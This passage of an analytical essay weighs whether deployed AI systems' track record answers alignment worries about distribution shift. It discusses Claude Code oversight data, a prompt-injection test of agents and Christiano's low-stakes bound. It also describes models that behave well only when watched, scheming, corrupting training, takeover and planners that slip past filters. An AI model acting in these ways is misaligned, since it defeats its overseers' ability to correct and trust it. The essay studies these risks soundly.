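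People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and give users something substantial to disagree with. Users probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because the model made a mistake, but the 39% rejection rate is still much better evidence of real review than a long series of approvals.

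Experienced users also supervise differently. According to Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet users also interrupted more turns (single stretches of work by the agent) as they gained experience, with the share rising from 5% to about 9%. This looks more like a change from approving every step to watching for problems than a loss of interest.

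About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent during about 3% of turns. Robotaxi companies refused to give Senator Markey a comparable figure, the proportion of cases in which human help changed the plan. The 3% estimate omits corrections that users request after the agent has finished.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The check replaces human approval, and a person goes back to approving actions only if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

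Early results from real use favour the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often either arrangement leads to harm overall.

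### The same attacks with and without safeguards

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs comes closer to separating the models from their safeguards. It used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, to try to make the agent leak private data or commit fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison, so they were new to all the models tested.

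| Share of attacks that succeeded | No added safeguards | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models at the time | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.0% | 5.8% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the check had very few left to stop, while OpenAI's check stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sol. This contrast resembles the one between the two robotaxi companies.

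Claude's low figure is evidence that the model itself is robust, because it remains low when the check is off. The attacks were new in detail, but they were prompt injections, which developers have known about for years and can train against. The evidence dates from July, and OpenAI has updated its check since. An attacker who could study the newest models and adjust the hidden instructions after each failure would probably succeed more often than one whose attacks were tuned on an older model.

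## What the record implies for the distribution-shift objection to alignment methods

In the prompt-injection test, Trajectory Labs switched a safeguard off and tried attacks that were new to the models. Alignment researchers worry about a much larger distribution shift, from conditions where people can correct an AI's mistakes to conditions where they no longer can. Some people treat the success of deployed systems as evidence in this dispute that trained behaviour usually persists when inputs change.

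### The objection, premise by premise

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Several of them come under the heading "The distributional leap". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make much the same argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. It runs roughly as follows:

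1. Developers can train and correct an AI only while its mistakes are survivable. They can't let a dangerous system attack its operators, mark that as a wrong answer and try again.
2. The AI will later work in conditions where a mistake could be fatal to everyone, because it has become more capable or has more options. Its good behaviour must then carry over "across a big distributional shift", in Yudkowsky's words.
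3. Good behaviour in training leaves the motives behind it open, because "there are many ways to perform well in training", according to If Anyone Builds It's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was*, a page of the supplement. An AI that learned to paint a barn red might have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approval.
4. Most of the motives that fit the training would lead to bad behaviour in the new conditions, and training does not reliably pick out the others.
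5. Nobody can learn from the failure, because nobody survives it.

The supplement's *A Closer Look at Before and After* concludes that developers would have to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without ever thoroughly testing their methods in the conditions that matter.

The third premise resembles the problem with models A and B, whose records looked alike because they differed only on rare inputs. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares an AI that deeply wants to help with one that has stranger drives that happen to coincide with helping. Both "would act helpful in the typical case", so they can be told apart only in unusual cases.

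Yudkowsky and Soares support the fourth premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet few were eager to donate to sperm and egg banks, which could have given them hundreds of offspring. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long critique of the book shortly before joining Anthropic, replies that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have given them a motive to pursue it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, so developers can try to direct its motives toward those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model could understand honesty without caring about it.

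### The reply that this proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something we know to be false. Critics of the fourth premise think it does this when it rests on nothing more than the number of possible motives. Their reply also has premises:

1. Every neural network has a vast number of possible solutions that fit its training data and fail elsewhere.
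2. If that were enough to predict failure on new inputs, then image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots should nearly all fail on them.
3. Many of these systems work well in the world, where inputs differ from the training data.
4. The number of bad solutions is therefore not enough. The pessimist needs a specific reason why training would find one of them.

Carlsmith thinks much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case amounts to the worry that "there are too many functions that fit the limited data you provide". He argues that worries this general cannot explain how well trained models already generalise.

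In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope mainly dispute a related claim, that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that behave well only to gain power later. They discuss an example in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the 992 would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any other problem right. If training picked among these functions at random, the network would get almost every new problem wrong, but it learned to add.

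Solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data exist close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed near many such solutions but still reached a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data, so something about the training method favours solutions that generalise.

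This defeats any version of the fourth premise that relies only on counting. It is weaker support for optimism about large shifts, because the new addition problems were the same kind as the old ones. Belrose and Pope also cite work that found performance in training to be an excellent predictor of performance on test sets that look fairly different, but that is a much smaller shift than an AI gaining the power to escape correction.

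The track record also reflects a selection effect, because companies drop products that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope write that if deep learning did not generalise as people want, "it wouldn't be economically useful", which is true of the products that remain on sale. Researchers also spent decades finding methods that stop networks from merely memorising their data, and they could recover from every failed attempt.

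### What the safeguards do to the evidence

The reply's third premise is also weaker if robotaxis and medical models work partly because people keep unfamiliar inputs away from them. Their success would then be poor evidence that trained behaviour survives uncontrolled distribution shift. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course makes the same point about ChatGPT, whose users check and edit what it writes. The lecturer thinks problems start when people trust such models without verifying their output.

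When a person checks a model's outputs, good outcomes can become much weaker evidence about the model itself. If one kind of model gets 99% of unfamiliar inputs right and another gets 80% right, twenty good outcomes in a row favour the first kind by about 71 to 1. If a person catches 95% of the errors, the rates of good outcomes rise to 99.95% and 99%, and the same twenty outcomes favour the first kind by only 1.2 to 1. It would then take about 450 good outcomes in a row to reach 71 to 1.

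Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment count strange behaviour by chatbots as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as evidence that it is easy. The complaint is fair. The calculation suggests that a good outcome should count fully as evidence when the model decided an unfamiliar case by itself, but much less when a person was ready to correct the result.

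Because driving and medical systems rely on human fallback and restricted operating domains, their record gives much less support than it otherwise might to the claim that machine learning handles distribution shift. It still gives some, since nobody helps a Waymo in the second before a collision. The evidence from general-purpose models is less affected, because benchmarks score their answers before a user can correct them. Assistants that learned to follow instructions mostly from English examples also follow instructions in other languages, which is a real change of input. But they had already read a lot of text in those languages, so even this shift is smaller than it looks.

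### Deploying advanced AI in stages

Developers could also use safeguards with advanced AI. If limits, review and retraining made mediocre driving software safe enough for public roads, they might do the same for an AI whose motives are somewhat wrong. So if safeguards explain why deployed systems have worked, the record is weaker evidence that models are robust but stronger evidence that systems can be safe without robust models.

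Carlsmith's version of this plan has something like an operating domain. An AI must follow instructions safely on the tasks and in the settings where people use it, but not on every possible input. Developers would restrict what it can do and make it more capable only while it has no opportunity to cause serious harm. They would then test it extensively at its new level of capability before giving it more important work. This way they test the model they will use, rather than relying on tests of a weaker predecessor.

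The plan works best if each step is small. An AI that developers had trained and tested on year-long research projects could move on to similar projects without a dramatic change of inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the steps will stay small. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligence would do so constantly, because it would have many more options and could invent new ones. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers a larger shift, to AIs with the power to do whatever they want, and calls it at least plausible that instruction-following would survive even that with today's training methods.

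MIRI separately objects to relying on limits because a system weak or confined enough to be safe does not stop somebody else from building a stronger one without limits. California could bar Waymo from every freeway in the state with one order, but no regulator has comparable authority over every AI developer in the world.

Waymo's expansion suggests a further difficulty, which is that widening a domain in stages finds some faults by letting them happen. The company prepared for freeways for years and expanded in steps, but still discovered the closed-lane problem when its cars drove into closed lanes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a fault can do before somebody corrects it.

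### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines this condition precisely as the low-stakes setting, in which any small set of decisions matters little and people care only about average behaviour over a long period. When the inputs change, the AI may do badly for a while, but developers keep collecting data and retraining it, so it adapts before the losses add up to much.

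The AI makes T decisions, one after another. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned AI would from then on. Two more quantities describe the stakes:

- ρ, the largest loss from one decision, is an upper limit on the difference Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′) between any two outputs.
- k, the retraining delay, is a number of decisions. Developers can train the model on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

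The goal is to keep the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned AI, to at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T).

To see where this comes from, write yₜ for the AI's actual output and yₜ* for what the aligned AI would have given. The future in which the AI gives yₜ and is aligned afterwards is the same as the future in which it has just given yₜ and now gives the aligned output at the next step. So Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*) = Uₜ(yₜ). When we add up the losses at each step, neighbouring terms cancel:

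U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T) = Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

The left side is the total loss from not having an aligned AI throughout. The right side is the sum of the losses from single decisions, and retraining can reduce these losses. Each loss is at most ρ, so an AI that never learned could lose as much as ρT over T decisions. Results from online learning, the study of systems that learn as they go, replace T with √T in this bound when the learning problem is convex, which roughly means that its error surface has a single valley. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Christiano expects a similar bound for them but does not prove one.

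Suppose a model decides on refunds for an online shop, and take the unknown constant to be 1.

| | Largest loss ρ | Delay k | Decisions T | Bound ρk√T | Loss with no learning ρT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | £1 | 100 | 1 million | £100,000 | £1 million |
| Refunds for longer | £1 | 100 | 100 million | £1 million | £100 million |
| Slow retraining | £1 | 10,000 | 1 million | £10 million | £1 million |
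| One disastrous option | £1 billion | 100 | 1 million | £100 trillion | £1,000 trillion |

The bound is 10p per decision in the first row and 1p in the second. If the service is worth £5 million over its first million decisions, losing £100,000 of that while the model adapts is acceptable. With slow retraining, the bound is higher than the most the shop could lose, so it is uninformative until √T exceeds k, which here takes more than 100 million decisions.

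The last row differs from the first only in that some output could lose £1 billion. Because ρ is a maximum, the bound rises a billionfold, even if the model never comes close to giving that output and the average decision is as trivial as before. The bound still holds, but it no longer rules out anything the shop's owners fear. Christiano calls the setting low-stakes because the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the damage the AI could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

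Robotaxis roughly fit the setting from a city's point of view, but not from that of someone a car injures. Waymo's fleet drove about 12 million miles between the first known school-bus incident and the first software fix. A child could have died in that time, though the company and its regulators could still have fixed the fault afterward. The delay is much longer in skin-cancer screening, because a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear, but each wrong decision affects one patient.

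Christiano assumes that developers have a good measure of which output was better, and does not claim that low stakes by themselves make an AI safe. Without such a measure, the situation could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand well enough to correct.

### Where the comparison with cars and clinics breaks down

Stakes are low only if AIs also cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control from the people who run it. The argument fails for an AI that could do so, because nobody would be able to retrain it. MIRI accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but says they "can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Developers could try to provoke dangerous behaviour early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if they foresaw the right problems and their solutions carried over to the real ones.

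Carlsmith's hope depends on a middle period in which AIs are capable enough to speed up alignment research but still too constrained to take over. A failed takeover attempt during that period would be survivable, and developers could study it. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether such a period will exist and last long enough to be useful. The record of machine learning in cars and clinics has little bearing on that question, because robotaxis could not prevent their own recall.

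Human fallback also assumes that people can tell whether an answer is right. A remote assistant can see that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and a biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous. If no reviewer fully understands an AI's proposal for a new way to train its successor, more reviewers or more time may not help. Retraining on their judgments could make things worse, since it would reward whatever convinced them. The problem is smaller for outputs that are easier to check than to produce, such as a computer-checked proof, and a cautious developer could begin with those.

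Copies of the same model can fail together, much as Waymo's cars all needed help at once in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails on a typical day and the rest carry on. If the failures all have the same cause, every copy fails on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. Both cases average one failure a day, but the second is more dangerous, and it would still have the better record in the 69% of years that pass without any failures.

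Carlsmith suggests that if a few copies misbehaved on strange inputs, people could use the many others to deal with them. That works if only a few copies fail, but not if most of them make the same mistake. It would be safer for people and models with different training to do some of the checking, since they are less likely to fail on the same inputs as the copies.

The move from supervised to unsupervised work can itself be a distribution shift. When Waymo removes the safety driver from a car, the road looks the same to the cameras, so the software should drive the same way. But a language model may read about its own circumstances, and some models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that had learned to behave well only when somebody was checking would pass every supervised test, but could behave badly once the checking stopped, because its inputs would no longer indicate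 supervision.

This can happen even if the model is not deceptive. A network that saw tanks only in daytime photographs and empty forests only at night could learn to detect daylight. Similarly, an AI that people had always supervised might never have learned what to do without them. Carlsmith is most worried about the deliberate version, scheming, and notes that it has no counterpart in ordinary machine learning, because an image classifier that does well in testing is not trying to mislead anyone about how it will do later. A silent trial can show that a kidney model fails in a new hospital, but only if the model gives the same answers whether or not anyone will act on them.

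A last difference is that a capable planner looks for its own unusual inputs. A taxi takes the streets that lead to its passenger's destination, whereas a planner compares many possible actions and picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than any good plan because the AI's standard is slightly wrong. An AI that carried out a random plan would almost never choose a harmful one, but an AI that compared 100,000 random plans and picked the highest-scoring one would do so more than 99.99% of the time. The supplement makes this point by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that optimisation often pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values.

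Carlsmith's answer is to use the AI's learned standards to screen plans rather than as targets to maximise. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Likewise, an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still reject every lie that matters if it only has to recognise lies, not maximise honesty. The filter's rare mistakes would do little harm if harmful plans worked no better than other plans. If they worked better, a strong planner would tend to find the harmful plans the filter misses, which Carlsmith counts among the main unsolved problems.

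### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

An AI system in unfamiliar conditions can fail because it can no longer act competently, or because it competently does something its developers did not want. These failures need different safeguards. A system that has lost its competence often stops, repeats itself or makes an obvious mistake, which a person or a time limit can catch. A system that is still competent will keep overcoming obstacles, which might include the safeguards.

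*Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* conjectures that an AI too far from its training to be aligned "won't act intelligently either". The post draws on a remark by Christiano that harmful behaviour has to use the model's intelligence, which training can develop only in the parts of the model it uses. One reply firmly rejects the conjecture on the grounds that the parts that worked in training go on doing the same thing afterwards, which may no longer be what people want.

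The CoinRun agents, which kept their skills but headed for the wall instead of the coin, are a small counterexample to the conjecture. Waymo's recalls are harder to classify. A car that misread a line of cones had lost competence, but the one that drove into deep water had detected the water. Neither was pursuing a plan that would have led it to resist being removed from the road. Most recorded failures of deployed systems are limited in this way, so we can learn little from them about how often capable systems would keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal.

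*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar point. It is concerned with systems that can "quietly plot" towards outcomes in the world, and considers people the only known examples. That claim is harder to maintain now that AI agents can finish whole freelance projects without help, which requires planning. Their behaviour is at least some evidence about whether systems that plan also follow instructions.

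Belrose and Pope doubt that a model contains a separate goal that could turn out to be wrong. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, some of which people describe as goals. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through more plans, it would settle on an absurd one that scores well, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than one that involves blackmailing the hospital's managers.

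The example gives good reason to doubt that more search always produces cunning. It is less reassuring about agents that developers train directly to achieve results in the world over long periods, because that training rewards plans that work. Even a hospital that never operates harms its patients, though people would notice the harm quickly.

Pessimists also argue that the world corrects mistakes of skill more reliably than mistakes of motive. An agent that misunderstands a database gets an error message and can try something else. If it has learned to value praise slightly more than giving honest advice, it gets no error message, and its users may be pleased. This would explain how competence could carry over to new conditions better than good intentions do. People can supply the missing correction when they are watching and can tell flattery from honest advice, so the argument applies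 most where supervision is weak.

Optimists can point out that a wrong goal has sometimes been easy to fix. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to teach the agent to collect coins, even though it could have learned some bizarre rule that happened to fit those few levels. Developers can't put a successful takeover into training in the same way, but they can train on many smaller temptations and check whether what the model learns carries over.

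Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". Both sides could accept that claim, because it does not specify whether the scenarios are those of training or those of later use. The optimists have good evidence when the two are similar. Carlsmith proposes training an AI to choose the actions that follow its instructions in one set of situations, then testing it in increasingly different ones. If the AI received no help during the tests, and they included situations in which nobody appeared to be watching, the results would bear on the dispute far more directly than another hundred million miles of safe driving.
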